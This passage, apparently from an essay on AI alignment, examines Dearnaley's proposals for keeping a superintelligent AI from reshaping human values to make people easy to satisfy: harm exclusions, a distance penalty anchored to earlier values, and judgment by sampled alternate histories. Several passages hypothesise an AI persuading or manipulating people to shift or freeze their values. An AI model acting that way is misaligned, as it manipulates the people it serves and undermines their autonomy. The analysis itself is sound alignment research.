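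A more modest version excludes only influence that harms people. Dearnaley would disregard changes in values that come from addiction, trauma or lies. This would rule out some of the worst ways to make people easy to satisfy, but it would still allow ordinary upbringing and honest persuasion, which can also lead people to many different values.

### Anchoring to earlier values

The government could instead use the values people held on a fixed date. Dearnaley considers the period just before superintelligent AI, which has the advantage of being real and well documented. But people in that period will have thought little about questions that arise later, such as whether to copy minds into computers, so their opinions will become less useful over time.

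A fixed date also doesn't remove the motive to influence people. In Carroll and colleagues' model, if Bob started as a conspiracy theorist and later changed his mind, an AI that served his initial values would turn him back into one. Updating the reference regularly might not help, since by then Bob might only ask for more of the same.

Dearnaley's distance penalty is less rigid than a fixed date. With it, the government would choose the policy with the highest

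V(a) − λ × d(F(a), v₀)

where V(a) is how highly people living under policy a would score it, d is a measure of distance between value systems, v₀ stands for the earlier values, and λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the distances are 0.5 for leaving the land wild, 2 for settling it and 6 for the persuasion campaign, with the same scores as before. The campaign wins if λ is below 0.25, settlement wins if λ is between 0.25 and about 1.33, and the wild landscape wins if it is higher.

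Even a weak penalty rules out the campaign here, but the choice between the other two policies still depends on λ, and Dearnaley has no method for setting it. He expects any search for a good λ to require simulating future cultures with superintelligent AI, which he considers intractable.

He does have a good reason for wanting an anchor and not just slower change. Suppose a society's values move randomly by about 1 point a decade. After 100 decades they will typically be about 10 points from where they began. If each step is half as big, they will still typically get that far, but it will take 400 decades. But if the values also move a tenth of the way back towards the starting point every decade, the typical distance levels off at about 2.3 points.

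The penalty applies equally to moral progress. Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 judging the America of 2000. Some would be horrified that federal law had overruled the states on slavery, and he thinks even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage. A strong penalty set in 1800 would have counted these changes as losses. It would also have given an AI a reason to discourage them, because the AI could reduce the penalty by persuading people to keep their old views.

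### Asking other histories

Dearnaley proposes sampling slightly altered histories and having their people judge one another's values, so that the people whose values a policy has shaped are not its only judges. The AI would aim for a society that ranks near the top in their combined opinion. A society shaped by the persuasion campaign would rank low if people in the other histories, who had not experienced the campaign, thought it had made its victims shallow.

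This remedy deals with the loop most directly, because a policy in one history can't change people's minds in another. It also needs only the general range of opinion across the histories, not a correct forecast of any one.

His own objection was that the histories would converge if people in all of them used the rule. A standard formula shows how quickly the sample would then lose its worth. If the opinions of n histories have an average correlation of r, they are as informative as

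n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. A hundred histories are worth about nine if r is 0.1 and only two if r is 0.5. Their agreement would then look like strong support for a policy but be little more than one opinion repeated.

Dearnaley suggests that the forecaster could assume nobody else uses the rule, but he thinks the histories might then drift so far apart that opinions from some of them would be of little use. He would like a weak pull that lets the histories differ without drifting too far apart, but he doesn't know how to design one.

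The other histories also contain superintelligent AIs, which may have made their own populations easy to satisfy. Dearnaley doesn't discuss this problem. He would discard histories where people have lost control, but this removes such populations only if the forecaster can recognise them, which may be hard because the people may feel entirely free. She could leave AI out of the sampled histories, but the people in them would then be judging a kind of society they had never experienced.
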